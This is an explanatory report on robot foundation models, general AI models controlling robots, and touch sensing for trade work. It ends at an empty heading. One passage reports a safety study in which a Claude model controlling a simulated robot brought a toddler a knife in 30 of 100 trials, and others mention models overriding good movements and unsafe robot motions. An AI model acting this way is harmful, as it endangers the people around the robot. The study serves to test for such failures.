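Google also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. A second Google model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google described the trial as a proof of concept and did not disclose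 how many attempts it covered, how long they took or how fast the line was running. Without the number of attempts, it is hard to know how reliable the 96% figure is. The work was also well structured, with known parts in known bins.

### World action models and GR00T 2

A vision-language-action model can't learn motions from ordinary video, because a clip of a plumber at work doesn't include joint angles or motor commands.

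A world action model can learn from video of people as well as from robot recordings, because it predicts future images as well as motions. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model predicts both how the arm will move and how the scene will look once the part touches the slot. Training can check both predictions against robot recordings, but only the predicted images against video of people. The model learns from the human video that parts slide, tip over and snap into place, so it needs the scarcer robot data mainly to connect those changes to the robot's motors.

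NVIDIA introduced its version, GR00T 2, on November 9, 2026. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that a single diffusion network predicts the images and the motions together. NVIDIA trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, so only about 5% of the hours came from robots. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of the human video for anyone to use.

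NVIDIA then tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on NVIDIA's blog (Docca, 2026), reports an average success rate of 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five. With no demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The article on Huxiu gives an average success rate of 40% for the same condition. Both figures can be correct, because a robot that completes most tasks only occasionally will have a low average success rate.

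The robot failed 60% of the time with no demonstrations, 29% with one and 5% with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and the fine-tuning took about half an hour on one high-end graphics card. A year earlier, Physical Intelligence had needed up to nine hours of data for most of Holson's tasks and succeeded 52% of the time. Part of the difference must come from the tasks. A demonstration in NVIDIA's test lasted well under a minute, and turning a sock inside out may be harder than most of the 50 tasks in that test. Even allowing generously for that, the amount of data needed to teach a short task seems to have fallen a lot.

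GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations that weren't recorded on the robot itself. In a chemistry test, a robot learned to line a funnel with filter paper and wet the paper only from human demonstrations, and it succeeded 65% of the time. A robot arm assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after people demonstrated the job only with handheld grippers. The robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements first. If this kind of transfer improves, a pipefitter could teach a robot by wearing a camera or using an instrumented tool, without learning to teleoperate it.

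For longer jobs, NVIDIA adds a reasoning model that plans the steps and checks the results, while GR00T 2 does the grasping and inserting. If a part falls, the reasoning model can use other tools to recover and then continue the job. With both models, the robot assembled each of three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 attempts out of 100, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. So the robot could fix many of GR00T 2's failures once they were detected, which is encouraging for work where dropping a screw is normal.

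A smaller version of the model, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on a computer inside a humanoid and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, or roughly eight predictions a second. A faster controller uses the predictions to move the robot's whole body while keeping it balanced.

Foxconn is applying the model to server assembly, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial tasks. But the results so far come from NVIDIA's own experiments, and 易 notes that the model has not yet been shown to run steadily for long periods in a complicated industrial setting.

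### Does more data keep helping?

The large spending on data collection is a bet that robots will improve steadily with more training data, as language models did. Several companies now have evidence for this, but all of them stand to benefit if it is true.

In a controlled comparison, GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA added human video to its training. This supports the idea that robots can learn from watching people, which Goldberg had doubted would happen soon. The share of tasks the robot finished was probably lower, because progress includes partly completed tasks. In the Robot Olympics, progress was 72% but the success rate was 52%.

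The startup Generalist AI has relied almost entirely on scale. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's GEN-1 model, trained on more than 500,000 hours of data, averaged 99% on several simple tasks in April 2026, up from 64% for the previous generation. More data may not explain all of the improvement, since companies usually improve the model and the training method at the same time.

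Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after one demonstration with no further training. A person uses a pair of handheld grippers to perform a task lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports average success of 59% across ten tasks, rising to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. The company says it never specifically trained the model to learn from one demonstration, and it describes the tasks as simple and short.

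In one demonstration, researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana on its side and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Repair work involves a lot of improvising with whatever is at hand, so this may be one of the more relevant results for the trades, although it is an anecdote with no reported failure rate.

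Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person human video and says it found the "first true scaling law in robotics". A scaling law is a regular relationship between the amount of data and the size of a model's errors, usually of the form

error ≈ A × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data and A and b are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Almost everything depends on b. If b is 0.3, ten times more data halves the error. If b is 0.1, ten times more data removes only about a fifth of it. The error in question is also usually the error in predicting images or motions, and nobody has a dependable way to convert it into the chance that a robot seats a gasket properly. A scaling law can therefore justify collecting more data without telling a contractor when the robot will be good enough.

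These datasets narrow Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap only slightly. A million hours of video is about 114 years of continuous recording, and GR00T 2's teleoperation data, which includes the motor commands, comes to less than three years.

### Practice in simulation

Training in simulation avoids wear on the robot and the work of resetting the task after each attempt. To teach a robot to mesh two gears, engineers simulate the arm, gears and shaft and let the arm try many thousands of times from slightly different starting positions. The reward might rise as the gear approaches the shaft and again when it drops into place. With enough practice, the arm can learn to turn the gear gently until the teeth line up, much as a mechanic would.

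Developers are now extending this approach from walking to fine assembly. Docca describes robots practicing in simulation to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab software trains thousands of simulated robots at once, and its latest version can model cables, cloth and many-jointed hands. In one test of handling objects by sight, the latest version trained robots up to 2.5 times faster than an older one. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these simulations, so it has a stake in their success.

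Simulation can also expand a limited set of real recordings. To train its GR00T N1 model, NVIDIA generated more than 750,000 artificial demonstrations in 11 hours. People would have needed about 6,500 hours to record that many. Adding the artificial demonstrations to the real data improved the model's performance by 40% compared with using real data alone.

Contact is hard to simulate, and bad estimates of friction are only part of the reason. Hard metal parts barely give when they touch, so the forces between them can rise and fall within a fraction of a millisecond. A simulator moves forward in small time steps, and between steps the parts can sink slightly into each other before the software pushes them apart. An overlap of a twentieth of a millimeter doesn't matter for a box on a shelf, but a gear may have only about that much room on its shaft, so a simulated gear can slide on smoothly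 where a real one would jam.

Real parts also have burrs, dirt and worn threads that the simulated ones lack. Engineers compensate by randomly varying friction, weights and positions during training, hoping that real conditions fall within the range. This works well if they know what to vary. It should work for new parts in hook-up, because the fittings are nearly identical and made to a known tolerance. It will help much less with a flange that has been rusting for fifteen years, because nobody has a good model of how that joint will come loose.

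Another option is to learn the simulator from video. NVIDIA's DreamDojo takes a robot's motor commands and generates images of what would happen next, without any hand-written physics. The company first trained it on 44,000 hours of first-person human video and no robot data. A learned simulator can pick up effects that engineers never thought to model, such as how a wet rag drags on a bench. But it learns only what a camera can see, and a bolt about to shear looks much like one that is just tight.

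### What the trades need and the tests leave out

Recent tests include folding laundry, tying a bow on a gift box, serving food with tongs, pipetting liquids, unscrewing jar lids, building toy trucks and sorting brackets. Nearly all involve light objects and gentle forces. Some trade skills, such as picking the right part out of a bin or starting a nut on a thread, overlap with these tasks, but others are almost entirely missing from the tests.

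Power tools are the clearest example. Holson's tool-use category consisted of a key, a knife and a spray bottle. Deburring is closer to shop work, but the example comes from one company and has no published success rate. A drill or grinder pushes back on the person or robot holding it. If a drill bit catches on a steel bar inside a concrete wall, the drill can twist faster than a model making eight predictions a second can respond, so a lower-level controller or a clutch in the tool has to handle it. The robot also has to choose a stance that can take the load before it starts drilling, which it doesn't practice when sweeping up toy blocks.

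Force is missing from most of the data as well as from the tests. The standard recording of video, state and action has no separate channel for touch. Human video, which now makes up most of the training hours, doesn't show how hard a person is pushing. A pipefitter who tightens a fitting to the right torque and one who stops halfway can look almost identical on camera. A torque wrench easily solves part of this problem, because it can stop at a set value whether a person or a robot is holding it. It is harder to rely on a tool to detect a crossed thread or a cable snagged inside a conduit. 易 also lists precise manipulation, touch and control of contact force among the things that still take a great deal of engineering.

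Flexible materials are better covered, but the examples are mostly cloth and plastic bags. A shirt is light, and a slightly crooked sleeve doesn't matter much. Heavy power cable can weigh several kilograms per meter, springs back toward the shape it had on the drum, and is damaged if bent too sharply. Thin data cables are closer to what robots can already practice. A startup called MicroAGI is using GR00T 2 and simulated practice to teach an arm to swap Ethernet cables.

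These gaps reflect what companies have chosen to record, and the trades could supply far more material than the industry now has. If cameras recorded a tenth of the 30 to 40 million working hours that Blaschitz gave for a large fab, that one project would produce three to four times as much human video as DYNA-2 learned from. Much of it would show people walking and waiting, and workers might reasonably object to being filmed to train robots that could replace them. The video would still lack measurements of force, so contractors would need to add gloves or tools that record it.

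## Can a general AI model operate a robot?

General AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, can operate robots, but they are slow and still often fail at delicate work. Companies build these models mainly for writing, coding and office tasks. If they could also operate robots well, robots might improve as fast as chatbots have, without companies first having to record years of robot data.

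### From remote work to robot work

Binder argued in 2026 that AI able to do all remote work could also run robots. People already drive vehicles, perform surgery and control robot arms by teleoperation. These jobs are remote work, so an AI that could do every remote job could do them too, as long as someone built a suitable robot. Binder expects such an AI to learn an unfamiliar machine much as a person does, becoming passable within hours and proficient within months.

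Binder thinks an AI that can do all remote work is unlikely to be hopeless with a robot arm, because doing all remote work takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to predict how objects will move. One could object that "remote work" normally means programming and paperwork, and that an AI could be excellent at both but still hopeless with a robot arm. Binder accepts that this is logically possible.

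The argument depends on that premise, which is doubtful for most office jobs. An engineer checking a pipe drawing needs spatial reasoning but can take ten minutes over it, and a scheduler never has to catch a slipping wrench. So AI could take over nearly all remote jobs while still being poor at controlling robots. The argument holds if teleoperation counts as remote work, but then an AI must already be able to run robots to qualify as AGI, so the argument doesn't help a factory builder predict when that will happen.

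Current models already do a lot of remote work, so testing them with robots partly shows whether a general model can operate one. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both through written questions and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates aren't typical, but the results show that good answers in text don't guarantee good behavior with a robot.

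### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The broadest test of the question comes from Anthropic. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve general models on toy problems such as balancing a pendulum, on a simulated arm, and on a simulated humanoid and four-legged robot. They also tried some models on a real four-legged robot. They connected the models to these machines in four ways:

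- The model chooses each force or movement itself, one step at a time (direct control).
- The model writes a program, which then runs the robot.
- The model designs a reward and uses reinforcement learning to train a small neural network, which then runs the robot.
- The model gives instructions to a controller that someone else has already trained, or corrects its movements.

How a model was connected to the robot mattered as much as which model it was. The arm had to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models controlled it directly, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and the worst completed none. Many attempts failed because the models misjudged positions. On ten of the tasks, the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move around the camera image to read off distances, and its success rate rose from 6% to 32%.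 Extra thinking time made little difference to the Claude models. A robot on a work site could get similar help from a cheap laser rangefinder.

Every general model completed many more tasks when it supervised a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct than when it controlled the robot directly. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general model accepted, changed or replaced it. But MolmoAct did even better on its own, partly because the general models overrode good movements. Supervision was useful mainly on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all on its own. The strongest general models completed some attempts at these tasks.

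Legged robots were harder to control. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor. Several wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, and with a trained walking controller they could steer it through simple spaces. On the real robot, no model completed a full loop of an office corridor. In another run, a model judged that a trash can was safely to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of meters.

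### The speed gap

Keeping a legged robot upright takes roughly 83 commands a second. Berman and colleagues report that general models produce only 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second without extra reasoning, so a robot would wait 2.5 to 5 seconds for each command and would probably fall before the second one arrived. The models would have to run 200 to 400 times faster. The researchers paused the simulation while a model worked out each command for a legged robot, so the models did poorly at direct balancing even though they didn't have to keep up in real time.

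A robot arm fixed to a bench doesn't fall over while it waits for the model's next decision, so slow control mostly just delays the work. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 28 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated tasks, more than ten times as long as a family of specialized models. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) describes a trial in which Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder. The article contrasts this with a BMW production line, where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part. Astra averages 18.56 seconds per decision, so it could make only about two decisions in that time.

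Installation work allows more time, because a pipe connection has no 37-second deadline and a robot can work through the night. But if a hoisted pipe swings, a cable springs back or a person steps in the way, a model that takes 18 seconds to issue a command will respond too late.

A general model can avoid the delay by writing a program in advance. NVIDIA's ASPIRE software has a model write a control program, run it, use the recorded images and collisions to find the cause of any failure, and correct the code. ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that the success rate on 80 simulated tasks reached 99% overnight when NVIDIA switched the underlying model to GPT-6 Astra.

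The approach also works on real hardware. Programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 ran a two-armed robot through eight tasks, 30 times each, with no model involved during the trials. They succeeded in 221 of the 240 trials, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026).

Such programs suit jobs in which the robot and workspace stay much the same but the objects vary. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of cables that bend differently every time. Hook-up partly fits that description. Breakdown repair fits it much less well, because nobody can write a program for a fault before finding it.

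### How much changed in the fall of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and researchers connected it to many kinds of robot within weeks. Two benchmarks have received most of the attention.

NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks, including picking and placing, stacking, rearranging and using tools. Each task has a written instruction, and software checks whether the robot followed it, according to NVlabs' *RoboLab*. The benchmark mainly measures whether a robot can understand a request and get ordinary objects to the right place. In an NVIDIA study, Astra succeeded at 74.8% of the tasks, beating several models built for robots, according to 易. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Astra reached 66.3% under direct control and needed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to reach 74.8%. A system built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 85.6%,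 compared with 51.0% for the best model trained on robot data, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

RoboDojo is harder. Its simulated version has 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, some of which test precision, memory or long sequences of steps. 易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 64.9% in the company's internal tests, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for Astra.

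The 64.9% for Fable 5.2 is probably a score rather than the share of tasks it finished. RoboDojo publishes both a score and a success rate, and a robot can score above zero on a task it never completes. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early evaluation of Astra, reported a score of 28.97 but a success rate of only 22.48%. Anthropic's figure for Astra is close to 28.97, which suggests that its figure for Fable 5.2 is also a score.

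In the early evaluation, Astra succeeded 30.5% of the time on tasks that tested generalization, nearly three times the rate of DM0.5, the best of 40 specialized models. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and DM0.5 about 17%. With a real arm, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Most hook-up work requires precision closer to that of the puzzle task.

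The newest models have improved even at precision tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index, in which general models now hold the top two places. The report found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading model's odds of outscoring a rival on these tasks rose 21-fold.

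General AI models do much worse on real robots than in simulation. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's real-robot version, the best model fully finishes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Playground calculates that after another year at the pace since September, the model would finish nine in ten, with each task taking about 3 minutes and costing $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of data is little evidence for the higher figure. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes one group that had to stop its real-robot trials because Astra's movements were unsafe.

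General AI models can control a simulated humanoid robot reliably in some tasks but rarely succeed in others. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models after five practice attempts at each task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test, and GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten of its attempts. But across all the models, the robot put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and it never got any laundry into the washing machine.

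### A slow model above a fast one

Many engineers now divide the work between models. A general model reads the instruction, plans the steps and checks the result, perhaps several times a minute. A robot foundation model turns each step into movements several times a second, and a simpler controller adjusts the motors even faster. NVIDIA used this arrangement when it added a reasoning model to GR00T 2.

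The idea of using a general AI model to operate a robot is older than ChatGPT. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces it to Google's SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model planned the steps for cleaning up a spill, such as fetching a rag and then going to the spill. Other software had to move the robot, which proved harder than planning the steps.

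In the July tests, general models made a good controller worse by interfering with it. More recent results are better, at least when the controller is weak. Huxiu reports that having Astra vet the movements a trained model proposed raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83%, with no new training data. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that Astra paired with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 48% of attempts on some of the RoboDojo tasks. The pairing cost less than direct control because it used only a little over half as many tokens (the units of text and images a model processes).

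Suppose a gas fitting on a new chip-making tool leaks. The general model would read the drawing, find the right line and detect that the installed pipe doesn't match the plan. It would choose which valve to close and which gasket to use, and later read the leak detector. The fast model would reach behind the frame, line up the two halves of the fitting and start threading the nut. The motor controller would hold the arm steady and stop turning the nut at the set torque.

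Finding an electrical fault also divides fairly well. An electrician guesses where the break is, puts a probe on two terminals, reads the meter and guesses again. Each round needs one decision, and taking 20 seconds to make it is tolerable because people also stop to think. The general model would need to remember what it had already tested, and current models seem able to do that. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of attempts at tasks that depend on memory, such as counting, compared with 60.8% for the best trained model, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026).

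Making the joint is harder to divide between the general model and the fast layer. A pipefitter who feels a thread bind backs the nut off at once, while a general model would receive that information only after the thread was damaged. The fast layer therefore has to make some decisions itself, and it has to sense force, which most of its training data doesn't include. A general model could take over much of the problem solving that Sakib and colleagues found in trade work, but the arm movements would still depend on the fast layer.

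### Will better general models bring better robots?

Two weeks before Astra's release, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). The paper argues that a smarter chatbot doesn't usually produce a better robot, because the small vision-language models that robotics companies build on are already good enough at understanding commands and recognizing objects. Progress in general AI and progress in robotics are therefore only weakly linked. But the paper adds that above some level of ability, general models might control robots themselves or greatly improve how companies train robot models. In that case, forecasts based on the growth of robot data would underestimate how fast robots improve.

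The fall's results favor the second possibility, at least for tasks that don't need much speed or touch. In a few months, general models went from failing nearly all direct-control tasks to leading the benchmarks, while Playground found that specialized robot models continued on their slower two-year trend. OpenAI also seems to be betting on the link. In November it dissolved its robotics research team and moved the researchers into the group that builds its main models, 易 reports.

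Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's control general AI models will take over. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. A robot would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

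It is also unclear whether the recent gains come from general ability. Across 21 general models, Playground found that better coders were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do far better with robots than their coding skill predicts, and general intelligence scores don't explain the difference. Playground suggests that the companies are now training their models specifically for robot use, but public results can't confirm this. If so, Binder's route from remote work to robot work is less direct than it looks, and progress in the trades will depend partly on whether AI companies train their models on tasks like pulling cable.

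## Is the robot's body or its control the limit?

Better AI models will help in the trades only if the robots they run are strong, sturdy and sensitive enough for the work. For light jobs that the robot can see clearly, existing bodies are mostly good enough and control is the limit. The body matters more when the work is heavy, lasts a whole shift or depends on touch.

### What teleoperation can prove

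Teleoperation can show whether a robot's body or its control is the limit. If an operator can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and an autonomous robot with the same body lacks only the control. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, apparently with people steering them. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software wasn't.

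A success can also show which senses a job needs. If an operator can do the job using only camera images, it doesn't require touch. But one success is weak evidence of endurance, since a motor that works throughout a demonstration may overheat within the hour.

When a person operates a robot remotely, failure is weaker evidence about the robot's body than success is, because the link between operator and robot may be at fault. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US has built remote manipulators for nuclear plants and other dangerous places. Draper's *Human factors in telemanipulation* draws on that experience and lists three ways a link can hinder the operator. The robot may respond late. The camera may show the scene from an odd angle, so that the gripper seems to move in the wrong direction. The link may also lose information. For example, an operator sees less on a television picture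 than with the naked eye. Practice reduces these problems but can't eliminate them.

Better software between the operator and the robot can make the same hardware look much more capable. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), operators took 48 seconds to pick up and place a rock with a joystick, but 18 seconds when software used the direction of their gaze to help. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), a robot hand given identical commands placed food successfully in eight out of ten attempts with software that corrected its grip based on force, compared with four out of ten without it.

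### Reactors, the seabed and a building site

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor near Oxford that ran until December 2023, has one of the longest records of teleoperated installation and repair. Radiation and toxic materials made the inside of the reactor hazardous, so operators worked through MASCOT, a two-armed manipulator on the end of a long jointed boom. Owen and Skilton explain in *Remote Handling at JET* how the operator feels what the machine touches. The operator moves a matching pair of arms, and each motor on the remote arms pushes in proportion to how far it lags behind the matching motor on the operator's side, which pushes in the opposite direction. When a remote arm meets an obstacle, the lag grows and the operator feels resistance.

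Operators have used MASCOT routinely since 1998 for jobs from welding and wiring to installing complex components, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They have also cut screw threads with it and handled parts weighing up to 250 kilograms, presumably using a hoist for the heaviest. These jobs cover a good part of what pipefitters and millwrights do, and the machine's force-feedback system dates from 1952. So a lack of suitable bodies can't be the main reason robots don't do such work today.

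In some ways, though, the work at JET was easier than repairing an unknown fault, and closer to connecting known equipment. Engineers made a special tool for each type of component and rehearsed the moves in virtual reality, and a typical shift needed six people in the control room.

Offshore oil companies have for decades used remotely operated vehicles to turn valves and plug in connectors at depths that divers can't reach. The underwater equipment usually has handles and fittings made for the vehicles' grippers.

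Remotely operated work is slow even for experts. Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues timed JET's operators as they placed and bolted 50 wall tiles of about 10 kilograms each (*Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?*, 2017). Excluding snags, two experienced operators typically took about 164 seconds per tile, and a newer one took 240. Snags accounted for 30% of the total time. In the worst case, a trainee lost 28 minutes to a tile that didn't quite fit. It needed a small adjustment that should have taken minutes, but the crew could not easily see what was wrong.

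The JET study has no hands-on times for comparison, but three other studies do. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues had two people teleoperate a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, on an active construction site. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) covers tabletop tasks such as picking up a pen, and *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) covers a fine instrument used inside the eye.

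| Job | By hand | Teleoperated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a tool about 4 meters to a bin | 4 s | 72 s | 18 |
| Painting a sheet of paper with a roller | 47 s | 149 s | 3 |
| Picking up a pen (best method) | 7 s | 31 s | 4 |
| Moving an eye instrument | 37 s | 111 s | 3 |

Handling things took three to four times as long by teleoperation. The slowdown was much greater for carrying the tool, because the robot had to walk and reposition itself. Much of the delay probably comes from the teleoperation link. For the eye instrument, the time gap shrank by about 27 seconds with each round of practice on the same hardware.

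The construction trial also shows how hard it is to tell whether the robot's body or its control caused a failure. Both operators delivered the tool every time but completed only 80% of the painting attempts, mostly because the robot failed to get or keep a firm grip on the roller. Either the hand or the hand-tracking system could have caused that. The motors also overheated in long sessions. This is more clearly a problem with the body, though the researchers think better control could reduce it.

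### Brooks's argument from touch

The best-known argument that robots' bodies are inadequate comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s and whose current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that people's skill with their hands depends on a sense of touch that robots lack. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Other receptors sense heat, and sensors in the muscles and tendons measure force.

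Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed the same person's fingertips, the task took about four times as long, with many failed attempts to pick up a match.

Brooks also argues that companies training humanoids on video are leaving out the most important information, which is touch. Machine learning did well with speech, images and text, he says, partly because engineers already had good ways to capture and store them, developed so that people could hear, see or read things from far away. No such technology exists for touch. Brooks also says that nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, which is why most factory robots still have simple two-fingered grippers or suction cups.

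### How far does the reply go?

Binder accepts that robot hands are far worse than human ones but thinks most work doesn't need hands like ours. People with numbed fingertips are clumsy, yet they can still hold a full glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Others farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and give almost no sense of touch. A robot doesn't have to hold a drill or a welding torch, because engineers can bolt the tool onto its arm.

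A reader raised a similar objection with Brooks, citing a law clerk born without a sense of touch. Brooks replied that such a person can live independently but can't reach into a bag's inner pocket and pick out the right object without looking. He added that many people without arms live well but can't do factory jobs unless someone reorganizes the work, whereas humanoid makers promise that nothing will need reorganizing.

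Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks doubts that today's humanoids, trained on video, can take over jobs as they are done now. Binder asks whether any machine could do the work, even if the tools or the job have to change. Binder's question is more useful to a company building a new factory, but a maintenance crew in an old plant often can't change the job.

Suppose a mechanic has to put a nut back on a bolt behind a flange, where one hand fits but the mechanic can't see. The mechanic finds the bolt with a fingertip, holds the nut against it and turns the nut backward until the threads drop into line, then turns it forward and stops if it binds.

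Binder's examples don't cover all of this. Prosthesis users rely on their eyes, which are no help here. People with numbed fingertips might manage, but they can still feel forces through the rest of the hand and arm, which a robot with no force sensing can't. Mounting the tool directly on the arm works best for the last step, because a powered nut driver can detect crossed threads from an early rise in torque. A tiny camera beside the socket could show where the bolt is, provided that the camera and the driver both fit in the gap and grease doesn't cover the lens.

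Binder concedes most of this. He expects blind work to be among the last to be automated, and he guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few percent of the tasks in physical production even with AGI controlling them. That is a small share of the economy's labor, but one nut that a machine can't reach can keep a whole production line stopped.

### New hands and a model for touch

Robot hands have improved since Brooks published his argument in September 2025. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes the Sharpa Wave, a human-sized hand with 22 independent movements. Each fingertip has more than 1,000 touch sensors, about as many as a person has receptors there, and the hand can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, roughly the weight of half a gram. But human receptors come in several kinds, including some that detect vibration or stretching of the skin.

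A robot has now done Brooks's match task too. In November 2026 the Chinese company ROBOTERA released a five-fingered hand that matches a wearable frame designed by NVIDIA. The frame records joint positions and fingertip forces while a person wearing it does a job by hand. After training on such recordings, NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model struck a match and lit a lamp in 75% of attempts, while two older models never succeeded, according to Gasgoo's *ROBOTERA Launches High-DoF Dexterous Hand, Integrates With NVIDIA GR00T 2 Ecosystem* (2026). The result counts against Brooks's pessimism about timing, but the recordings included force, which fits his view that robots need data on touch.

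Touch data from one type of sensor is usually useless for another. Some sensors measure electrical resistance under pressure, some track changes in a magnetic field, and some use a tiny camera to record how a soft surface deforms. On November 10, 2026, Robbyant, a robotics subsidiary of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, released LingBot-Touch, a model that reads data from all three types. Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026) reports that anyone can use it under an open license.

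*Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a touch model trained on about 5,000 hours of recordings, two thirds from people wearing sensor gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. The researchers mapped every sensor's measuring points onto one standard fingertip. During training they hid 80% of the points, and the network learned to predict a compressed description of the missing contact from the remaining points, so nobody had to label the forces. The trained model passes its description of each contact to whichever model controls the robot.

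The researchers then tried LingBot-Touch on 26 real tasks, such as twisting off caps, closing zippers and moving eggs. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded 48% of the time without touch and 70% with LingBot-Touch. Three other models gained between 14 and 25 percentage points.

Feeding raw sensor readings to the same four models helped at most half as much, and sometimes made performance worse. One model's success rate at moving eggs fell from 65% to 29%. LingBot-Touch also did well with only 96 measuring points per finger, far fewer than the Sharpa Wave provides. So part of the apparent limit of robot hands is a limit of control, because the sensors already collect information that most models can't use.

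The tests closest to the hidden nut were in simulation, where a Sharpa Wave hand using LingBot-Touch assembled a nut 87% of the time, compared with 28% without touch. Touch also raised its success rate at grasping objects it could not see from 34% to 85%. Simulators are weakest at modeling this kind of contact, so a real rusty thread would probably be harder.

LingBot-Touch covers only the fingertips, and the researchers tested it on just two types of hand. Its 5,000 hours of data are about one-eightieth of the amount of human video used for GR00T 2. Hand tools are also still difficult for robots to use. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) includes tests of hammering, driving screws and changing a light bulb. An autonomous system trained specifically to use tools succeeded at most 26.7% of the time on one task and failed at the others.

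### Strength, endurance and dust

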